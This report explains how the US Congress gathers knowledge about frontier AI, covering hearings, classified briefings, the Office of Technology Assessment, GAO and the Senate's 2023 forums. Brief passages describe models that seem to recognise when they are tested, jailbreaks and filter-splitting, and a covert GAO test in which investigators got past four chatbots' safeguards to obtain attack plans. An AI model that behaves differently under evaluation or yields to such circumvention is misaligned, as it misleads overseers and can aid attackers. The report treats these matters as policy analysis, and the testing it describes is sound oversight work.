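# How the US Congress learns about frontier AI before it legislates: briefings, forums and federal frameworks

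## How Congress informs itself about a technology

The United States Congress has heard about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in public hearings, closed forums, company demonstrations and classified sessions. As of early December 2026, it has passed no general law on the most capable AI systems. One difficulty is that the companies such a law would regulate know the most about these systems. A small number of companies build them in private laboratories, and they have unpublished test results, records of what went wrong, and models that no outsider has used. When Congress legislated on nuclear weapons, by contrast, the government owned most of the secrets, so Congress could question federal officials.

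### What a legislator would need to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, so each law or bill needs its own definition, which lawmakers have often based on the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose a "systemic risk". A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes it convenient for a statute, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

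Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it responds well. Because they don't write its abilities in line by line, they have to test it to find out what it has learned. A test is usually a scored set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering laboratory questions that a specialist would find hard. The score depends heavily on the conditions. A model will do better with good tools, many attempts and its safeguards switched off than with a single attempt and no tools, so a poor result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what it could do. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. A legislator who hears that a model "passed" has learned little without knowing which version the testers used and what they let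 it do.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a capable model from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on what users type and what the model answers, and watch accounts for misuse. A user may still find a wording that gets past the refusals (a "jailbreak"), or split a forbidden request into parts that look harmless to the filter. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without filters.

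What Congress learns about frontier AI goes out of date. Developers release new models several times a year, while a Congress lasts two years and a bill can spend most of that time in committee. Testimony about what models cannot do may describe systems that few people still use by the time Congress votes. Congress can require a process by law, such as testing before release, and leave the details to an agency. The agency then needs current knowledge, but Congress still has to know enough to choose the process.

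### The path of a bill, and where information enters

A bill on frontier models follows the same process as bills on other subjects. The Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan agency that does research only for Congress, describes the steps in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Only a member may introduce a bill. Staff usually turn the idea into legislative language with help from attorneys in their chamber's Legislative Counsel office. Staff first draw on technical knowledge at this stage, from whichever company, academic or advocacy group they happen to consult.

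In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. The Senate nearly always refers a bill only to the committee that covers its main subject. A bill on frontier models may involve commerce, labour and national security, so the referral determines which members will study it closely.

Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which ones get attention. The chair may call a hearing, a formal session with witnesses that is normally public and on the record. Members and staff also gather information in informal briefings. The Congressional Research Service notes that a bill can advance without a hearing, so Congress is not legally required to inform itself in these ways before it legislates.

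Ordinarily, a committee does have to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair normally chooses the text, and committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the result, so much of the persuading has to happen earlier. House rules require the chair to publish the text only 24 hours ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), although several committees set longer periods. An outside engineer who notices that a definition of "frontier model" covers the wrong systems may have only a day to tell someone before the markup.

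After the committee reports a bill, party leaders matter more than experts do. House leaders bring most bills to the floor under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Other bills usually come up under a special rule written for each bill by the Rules Committee, which the majority leadership controls in practice. In the Senate any member can threaten extended debate, and ending it usually takes 60 votes.

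Even the largest Senate committees have fewer than 30 members, so to reach those 60 votes, a committee that has studied AI for a year still has to win over dozens of colleagues who have not. A briefing open to all 100 senators is an attempt to close that gap. The Senate held its first classified AI briefing of this kind in 2023, and another was requested in 2026.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Because overrides are rare, sponsors have to consider the president's position from the start. A bill lapses if it has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsor must begin again. The last chance to pass it is the lame duck session, between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

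### Three kinds of framework, and preemption

People in Washington use "framework" for documents that are tied to this process to very different degrees. A policy framework outlines principles or recommendations for legislation. A president or a group of senators can publish one quickly, and it has no legal force.

The testing framework is a document setting out the executive branch's voluntary procedure for testing frontier models. Officials completed it in August 2026 but did not publish it. It covers what developers and government testers do with a model, and Congress did not vote on it.

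A framework bill would set general federal rules for frontier AI, whereas a narrower bill deals with one use, such as deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people). Like any other bill, a framework bill has to pass through every step above.

Any framework bill has to address preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress can decide how far a statute overrides state law. It can set a minimum that states may exceed, set a uniform rule that they may not add to, or forbid state rules while putting few federal ones in their place. A member voting on preemption therefore has to judge both the bill and the state laws it would override, and the companies subject to them have an interest in how members compare the two.

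### The channels compared

Congress hears from experts in several ways, which differ mainly in whether people who were not present can later check what the experts said.

| Channel | Who speaks | Who may attend | What record remains | How a claim can meet a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Witnesses whom the committee invites or subpoenas | Committee members, press and public, unless the committee votes to close it | Written statements and a transcript | Questions from both parties, rival witnesses, later checking by anyone |
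| Closed briefing (private, unclassified) | Companies, academics or officials | Members or staff whom the organiser invites | No public record | Questions in the room |
| Classified briefing | Usually executive-branch officials | Members, and a few cleared staff where the organisers admit them | No public record | Questions in the room, from people who may not consult outsiders |
| Staff briefing | Companies, agencies, researchers | Aides | Aides' own notes, if unclassified | Aides can compare several briefers |
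| Support-agency report | Nonpartisan analysts | Anyone, if the agency publishes it | The document | Readers can check its sources |
| Site visit or demonstration | The company's own staff | Invited members or aides | Usually none | Visitors can ask to try something unscripted |

Hearings have the most elaborate protections, which the other channels mostly lack. The chair of a House committee must normally announce a hearing a week ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service. Witnesses submit written testimony in advance as far as practicable, and the committee posts it no later than the day after they appear. Witnesses from outside government must attach a curriculum vitae and disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject and date from the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are directors, officers or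 advisers of an organisation with an interest in the matter. Members would already know of an AI executive's interest, but they may learn from this disclosure that a professor sits on a company's advisory board.

The minority party can insist on choosing witnesses for at least one day of a hearing. Each member has five minutes to question each witness, and a committee may allow longer periods, up to an hour, with equal time for the two parties. Five minutes is little time to find out how a company measured its model's skill at hacking, especially if the witness answers slowly. But House rules require a substantially verbatim record, so a witness who understates a risk may have to explain that testimony months later. *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes the questioning as a chance to build a public record that can support later action.

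A House committee can close a hearing only by a recorded vote, usually with a majority of its members present. The main grounds are that an open hearing would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law-enforcement information, or violate a law or House rule. A separate procedure covers testimony that might defame or incriminate someone. Commercial confidentiality is not one of the grounds, so a company that wants to show members an unreleased model has good reason to prefer a private briefing, where it does not have to file a disclosure form or face an opposing witness.

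Another difference is that the standing rules of the U.S. Senate allow each standing committee to subpoena witnesses and documents, including the test results behind a company's reassuring summary. At a briefing the company decides what to bring, and at a demonstration it also chooses the tasks. A demonstration can show convincingly that a model is able to do something, but it is poor evidence that the model cannot do something or will refuse reliably. A few prepared examples are almost no guide to what a determined user could get it to do in a thousand attempts.

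Support agencies offer slower and more independent help. The main ones are the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost. The Congressional Research Service describes its services as including reports, memoranda, seminars and tailored briefings, and says its work must be confidential, objective and nonpartisan. Members can ask its analysts basic questions without embarrassment. But the analysts cannot see companies' internal information, so they depend largely on what developers, officials and outside researchers choose to disclose about frontier models.

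### The rules for a classified session

In a classified briefing, officials share information that attendees may not repeat. The agency that produced the information classifies it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage disclosure would do. Intelligence about sources and methods is often further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Officials who make a claim to Congress can therefore also decide whether members may mention it.

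Members read or hear the most sensitive material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room certified as protected against eavesdropping and intrusion. The House has one three levels beneath the Capitol, and there are others around the complex, the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Not Mar-a-Lago* (2022). Senator Bob Casey, then a member of the Intelligence Committee, told the AP that staff often put papers in a locked bag even to carry them some 30 feet from the committee's offices to a SCIF. In a memo, the Office of Senate Security directs couriers to bring classified material to its own room in the Capitol Visitor Center, though a few committees may receive it directly.

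Senators and representatives need no security clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that requiring one would add to the qualifications for office fixed by the Constitution. By tradition, the government also treats members as trustworthy because of the office they hold. Their access is still limited by the principle of "need to know", and agencies provide what they consider necessary for Congress's legislative work, for example to the committee that oversees a secret programme. For some covert operations, the executive branch may notify only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the two chambers and of their intelligence committees.

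Representatives must swear once in each Congress not to disclose classified information without authorization, but the Senate does not require this oath of its members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The limits on staff come from the same report.

Congressional aides need a security clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A representative may have up to two cleared aides in the personal office, and neither may have access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The House does not grant interim clearances. A senator may also have two cleared aides, plus one cleared fellow or official on loan from an executive agency and one cleared system administrator, and can ask the party leaders for a waiver. Senators on the Armed Services, Foreign Relations, or Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs committees,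 or on the Appropriations subcommittees for defence and foreign operations, may have one more cleared aide. Serving on the Commerce Committee does not entitle a senator to the extra aide.

These limits matter more for AI than for most secret subjects. An office with two clearances will tend to give them to the aides who handle defence and foreign affairs. An aide who has followed AI for years, and who would notice if a briefer confused a model's scores with and without safeguards, may be left out of the briefing. In the House, if the briefing includes SCI, no aide from a member's personal office can hear that part. Committee staff have separate rules, under which the chair decides which posts require clearance, but an aide who works for both a committee and a member counts against the member's limit.

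Committees set their own terms for attendance and note-taking at closed sessions. When a representative from outside the House Intelligence Committee asks to attend one, the chair decides in consultation with the senior minority member. The committee can refuse, offer a briefing in place of the documents, or grant partial or full access. It also decides whether the visitor may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and the executive branch can ask for tighter limits. The House Armed Services Committee is more open, and its rules give access to any House member who requests it and has the appropriate clearance and need to know. House precedent forbids members from copying the records of a committee's closed sessions or taking personal notes from them.

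Members must keep what they learn in a closed session confidential after it ends. Testimony from a closed House committee session can be released only if the committee votes to do so with a majority present. Under Senate Rule XXIX, a senator who discloses secret or confidential business, including committee business, can be expelled, according to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 110th Congress*. The duty can also cover unclassified material. In the 1980s, Senator Patrick Leahy announced that he would leave the Intelligence Committee after he let a reporter see a draft report that was unclassified but confidential to the committee, according to the Associated Press.

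The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution and punishment by courts for their legislative acts. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), which followed a senator's reading of classified papers to a subcommittee, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the clause also covers an aide's acts if it would protect a member who performed them. Members still answer to their own chamber and to voters, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Speech or Debate Clause*. A senator who read secret test results into the record might therefore avoid prosecution but still lose the seat.

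### What secrecy costs in the argument for a bill

Classification lets officials tell members things they could not say in an open hearing, such as how testers found a weakness or what a foreign laboratory has achieved. But the secrecy becomes a problem later, when a bill needs votes. A senator persuaded by a classified briefing cannot explain why at a markup, in a floor speech or to a newspaper at home, and cannot share the reasons with the aide who will draft an amendment unless that aide has the right clearance. The senator can ask colleagues for trust or urge them to attend a briefing themselves. Opponents cannot publicly rebut a classified claim, and an outside scientist who might know it is wrong never hears it.

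How much this secrecy matters depends on the bill. Congress can fund a secret programme for secret reasons, because the people who carry it out will have access to them. A law on frontier models would bind companies and displace or supplement state laws, and its sponsors have to defend it to people without access. They will probably need facts they can repeat in public, from a source such as an unclassified summary or testimony at a later open hearing.

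Either chamber of Congress can debate classified information by clearing its galleries and going into secret session. In the Senate, this takes only a motion and a second. As of December 2014, the Senate had held 57 secret sessions since 1929 and the House four since 1830, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. Several of the Senate's sessions concerned weapons technology, including debates on anti-missile systems in the 1960s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. These sessions let senators discuss classified facts with one another, which briefings by officials are not designed for.

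The House has also heard from an outside expert behind closed doors without holding a formal secret session. In March 1999 a former defence secretary who had chaired a commission on the ballistic missile threat presented highly classified material about that threat to the House. The public may not learn what was said even in a formal secret session, because a Senate transcript stays sealed until the Senate votes to open it, and a House transcript that members decline to release may remain closed for 30 years or longer.

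## The Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it

Congress created its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in October 1972, first funded it in fiscal year 1974 and closed it in 1995. OTA's job was to tell committees, before they decided whether to fund or regulate a technology, what good and harm it was likely to do. Its staff produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment*, last updated in 2020.

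The office was small. Congress gave it $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. From 1985 the law capped its permanent staff at 143. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* gives a figure of 200, probably because it includes contractors, whom OTA seems to have started counting in 1992.

Members of Congress wanted the Office of Technology Assessment because they distrusted their sources. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. Most experts on frontier AI work for companies, but Bartlett's complaint still largely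 applies.

### How OTA carried out a study

The office was governed by a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split equally between the parties, whatever the size of the majority. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. A committee chair could request a study, either personally or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also commission one, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress who wanted a study had to persuade a committee chair, the board or the director.

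Staff first worked out the scope of a study with contractors and a panel of outsiders, which often included representatives of groups with a stake in the outcome. They gathered evidence, wrote a draft and sent it to outside reviewers. The finished report set out several policy options without recommending any. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in 2006 that this was because many members do not want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each. He contrasted this with the National Academies, the chartered scientific bodies that also advise Congress, whose panels generally try to agree on a recommendation.

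The law also required executive agencies to give OTA the data it asked for, and a majority of its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. An office with the same powers could, in principle, demand a developer's unpublished test results, though with a board split evenly between the parties, at least one member from each would have to agree. The 1972 act barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so an office under the same rules could not easily check those results itself and would probably have to pay someone else to test a model.

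### The quarrel over missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The next year OTA published a background paper on the space-based part of the plan by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter examined what lasers and particle beams would have to do to destroy missiles in the few minutes their engines were burning, and how the Soviet Union might respond. He concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be the basis of national policy.

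The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in a 1984 paper that at least part of OTA had put the political goal of discrediting SDI ahead of objective analysis. It also accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information. Experts from the SDI office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's technical accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, then chose three analysts to review it, and they commended the work and told him not to withdraw it. The review did not end the dispute, because Heritage objected that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

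In the same paper, Heritage praised OTA's independence and called its quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. It worried most about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Senator Jesse Helms was harsher, saying in 1988 that OTA had been obsessed with proving SDI wrong since Reagan announced it. Rush Holt, a physicist and former House member, answered in 2016 that OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so.

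Congress kept funding SDI, though it appropriated less than Reagan asked for. It is hard to tell how much OTA had to do with that, since many other physicists were making the same case. OTA's 1983 review of lie detectors is more clearly connected to a law. The review found very little scientific evidence that polygraph tests worked for screening employees, and five years later, in 1988, Congress barred most private employers from using them.

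### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on legislative-branch spending, conceded that OTA had done a good job but argued that it duplicated other resources. He said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) also had scientists, and that Congress could turn to the National Academies or private contractors.

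Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed, telling the Senate that GAO employed auditors and accountants and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests. Both agencies were also likely to face smaller budgets or more work. In the House, Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut the cost from about $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed a merger because it thought the two bodies worked too differently and the Research Service would suffer. Congress closed OTA and did not transfer its staff.

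OTA's cost was trivial in a federal budget, so it can explain only part of the decision to close the office. An older complaint was that OTA was slow, since a full study generally took 18 months or longer. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came well after members had made up their minds. OTA's defenders pointed out that its staff also testified, gave briefings and wrote shorter memoranda. Holt added that many of the reports were still useful a decade after the office closed.

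Walker's objection is stronger for frontier models than it was for missile shields because the models change so quickly. But the defenders' reply is stronger too. Some questions change more slowly, such as how to write a definition that will still work for the next model or which kinds of tests outsiders can check. A committee could also have asked OTA's permanent technical staff a question in the week before a markup, even if no report was ready.

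The suspicion of bias did OTA the most lasting damage. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called it the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing the agency back. An evenly divided board did not prevent the suspicion. Democrats held the House throughout OTA's operation until 1995, and committee chairs could request studies, so Democrats had more say over the choice of subjects. Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, made the more basic criticism that analysts cannot avoid value judgments when they decide which effects of a technology to study, and that OTA's approach tended to hide this.

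### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a board, without passing a new charter. One precedent is the Administrative Conference of the United States, which Congress also defunded in 1995 and revived in 2009 with $1.5 million. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for OTA, but the final spending law left the money out.

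The year before, Congress had commissioned a study of its own needs from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body of experts on government. The academy reported in 2019 that Congress was less able to use advice than it had once been. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and personal offices were spending more of their fixed budgets on constituents' messages. Many members and aides also lacked contacts among experts. According to the American Institute of Physics, people interviewed for the study wanted a standing roster of experts to replace the separate lists each office kept.

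The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees hire specialists. It did not evaluate a revival of OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, told Congress that this did not mean the panel thought revival was a terrible idea. But he said Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive it, and he doubted that support for a new office would last.

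The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in 2018 that reviving OTA was the easiest way for Congress to improve its knowledge of technology. Harvard's Belfer Center agreed in 2019 that Congress needed a new body for science and technology, but said Congress was already "one of the most advised bodies in the world." The center thought the main problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. If so, another good report on frontier models would help only if a committee had an aide with the time and background to use it.

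### The support agencies today

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) had about 600 staff in 2020, including some 320 analysts and attorneys. For fiscal 2024 Congress gave it about $136 million to cover every subject on which members legislate. CRS mostly answers specific requests within hours, days or weeks, which suits the pace of Congress better than OTA's studies did. The law does not require it to carry out technology assessments. In 1999 its managers spread many of its science analysts among units for energy, health, defence and other fields. They believed this gave members more complete analysis, but Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, thought it seriously diluted the agency's coverage of science policy.

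GAO has taken over more of OTA's role. It began with a pilot study of biometrics for border control in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which started with 49 people and planned to grow to between 100 and 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. The team spends only part of its time on assessments because it also audits federal science programmes and advises on engineering costs. GAO as a whole received about $812 million for fiscal 2024.

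Critics doubted that an auditing agency could do the same job. By 2020 some had complained that GAO's culture centred on investigations, that it lacked OTA's in-house experts and that its reports contained few policy options. GAO has changed on the last point. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, lists 16 policy options under four goals and, like OTA's reports, presents them as options to choose from. For the report, GAO staff reviewed the literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts.

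The options include expanding the environments in which people test AI and requiring human approval for consequential actions that an AI system initiates. GAO addressed them to agencies, standards bodies and industry as well as legislatures, so a committee would have a good deal of work to do to turn one into a clause in a bill. GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive cyber capabilities of generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. A law that only required developers to test for dangerous hacking skills would therefore leave someone else to decide what counted as a pass.

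Members can also ask GAO for a narrower investigation. In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger, who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, requested a review of how terrorists might use AI. He wrote that the threats were "not well understood", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). The House had passed his bill on the same subject four months earlier.

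### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to find out how people could misuse AI products that anyone can buy. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most used products, to see whether they would help someone plan an attack. GAO released the results on 18 November.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four chatbots produced plans the investigators judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Each time, the products refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but GAO thought assembling it without the chatbots would have taken weeks or months.

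The test is strong evidence that people could defeat the safeguards on these products in spring 2026. It is weaker evidence about how much a chatbot would help an untrained attacker, because the testers were professional investigators, and GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported for the Associated Press that some details in the plans were also wrong. Google responded that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

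Unlike in a company demonstration, a congressional agency chose the tasks for this test. It did so without telling the companies, and it published a 61-page report with their replies. The agency did not need access to secret models or a classified room, so any senator can cite the result on the floor. But the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and developers were already selling newer models by the time the public could read about it.

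Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. According to Mascaro, she told reporters, "We need to act now." She announced that one of the committee's first hearings will deal with AI risks and ways to improve safety.

### Borrowed experts

Some congressional offices get technical help from fellows, specialists who join the staff for about a year at little or no cost to the office because an outside organisation pays them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. The newer TechCongress places people with backgrounds in computing, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service concentrates on AI and biotechnology. A fellow who has trained AI models can quickly tell a senator whether a proposed definition makes sense.

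The dispute is over who funds the fellows. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was funded chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and had ties to leading AI companies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing and towards speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that would suit the largest developers. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices. The organisers replied that funders did not direct the fellows' work.

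That may well be true, but it does not fully answer the criticism, because a funder can influence an office just by deciding which kinds of expert to pay for. OTA avoided this problem because Congress paid for it. Still, few offices can match what an AI company pays an engineer, and if the fellows left, many would have nobody with an engineer's training.

### AI tools in congressional offices

Members and aides also learn about AI by using it. In 2023 the Senate allowed three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, a policy of October 2025 created two tiers of approval, and in March 2026 Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT became the first tools to reach the higher tier, which covers official Senate data. Under the approval memo, published in full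 in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, every Senate employee can have Copilot and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo suggests using Copilot for drafting, research and briefing material.

The House adopted its own policy in September 2024. Staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decision, but need a manager's approval to use it to draft talking points or letters to constituents, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. Current guidance also forbids staff to use AI to finalise legislation, though it may help to write a bill. The House has approved Claude as well as the three chatbots that the Senate allows. In 2025 it bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which were in use by August 2026.

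The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen members and aides for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published that month. Most of the aides said they did not know the rules, and no one interviewed could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them. Aubrey Wilson of the nonprofit PopVox Foundation told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the standards for approving them, so the public cannot check either.

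An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, complete with its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use such tools. Another Republican aide told The Washington Post that he wrote appropriations amendments with Copilot, and that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions. If a committee did the same for a hearing on AI companies, it would be using one of those companies' products to help choose the witnesses and write the questions.

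Some offices set stricter limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final texts such as speeches. They must take training, and the office makes unannounced checks. Training can be quite basic. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, a trainer describes explaining what a language model is and showing aides how the approved models answer the same question differently. The trainer says many aides have fallen behind simply because they never have free time.

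Aides learn some things from everyday use that a briefing may not teach them, such as that a chatbot will occasionally invent a bill. They learn much less about frontier models. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, that Senate offices may not use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety and regulation. There are sound reasons to keep a powerful system away from Senate files, but an aide who has only used a chatbot to tidy up memos will find it hard to judge a warning about systems that work on their own for days, and has to rely on the companies to demonstrate them.

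## The Senate's AI briefings and forums of 2023

In 2023 the Senate tried to get expert advice on AI without a permanent office like OTA and without relying only on committee hearings. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, organised the effort with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They held three briefings for all senators that summer and nine closed forums that autumn. In May 2024 they published recommendations, which they called a roadmap. The House set up its own task force the same year.

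### Three briefings for all senators

On 13 June 2023 Antonio Torralba, a machine-learning professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, briefed senators on what AI could and could not yet do. The Congressional Record (2023) describes this as the first all-senators briefing solely on AI. Attendees called it "AI 101", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘AI 101’ briefing draws strong interest from senators*.

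The classified briefing took place on 11 July in a secure room (SCIF) at the Capitol. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* listed four briefers: Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary; Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser; and Trey Whitworth, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. About 70 senators came, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The officials discussed how the United States was using AI for national security and what its adversaries were doing with it.

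Senators spoke to reporters afterwards only in general terms. John Kennedy of Louisiana made the same joke after both briefings, that AI could make our lives better if it didn't kill us first. In The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said he was more worried than ever and that the Senate needed to legislate. Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said he did not yet know enough to understand what Congress would be regulating. Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, described the session as a broad introduction. If he was right, officials could probably have given much of it in an open session, where senators' AI aides could have listened.

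The last briefing, on 26 July, covered the future of the technology. The speakers came from Argonne National Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as Schumer had announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said the message was "overwhelmingly" about the need to invest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023). This message is unsurprising because the agencies carry out or fund research, though they may well have been right.

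### Schumer's framework

On 21 June, between the first two briefings, Schumer presented a policy framework he called SAFE Innovation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said innovation had to remain the "north star". SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered workers' jobs as well as foreign threats, and foundations meant democratic values, especially fair elections.

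Explainability was the most technical item. Schumer wanted companies to tell users, in simple terms, why a system had given a particular answer, without having to reveal their algorithms, but he acknowledged that even experts could not always explain the answers. Explainability was therefore closer to a research goal than a rule Congress could write into a bill.

In the other half of the speech, published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that hearings were essential but too slow on their own, with each member asking about a different issue for five minutes. He said AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed putting people who disagreed around one table to do "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still write the bills. After the classified briefing, he said that comprehensive legislation would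 take months rather than years, according to Akin's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023).

### How the forums worked

The first AI Insight Forum, on 13 September 2023, brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman to the Capitol along with union and civil-rights leaders. Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). The organisers kept the press out, and senators in the audience could not question the executives directly.

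Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and every hand went up. The question was too broad to reveal much, because an executive who wanted voluntary standards and one who wanted compulsory licences could both say yes. Arvind Krishna of IBM spoke against the licences that some other companies favoured. Schumer said afterwards that there was no consensus on licensing or testing, according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

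The later forums were shorter and had fewer celebrities. In the table below, the participant numbers come from the lists that the four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in their roadmap. The attendance figures come from Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), except the one for the innovation forum, which comes from VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*.

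| Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants listed | Senators attending at least part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 31, including some executives' deputies | More than 65 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | About 20 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Not recorded |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | Not recorded |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 besides the hosts, counting both forums that day |
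| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | See above |
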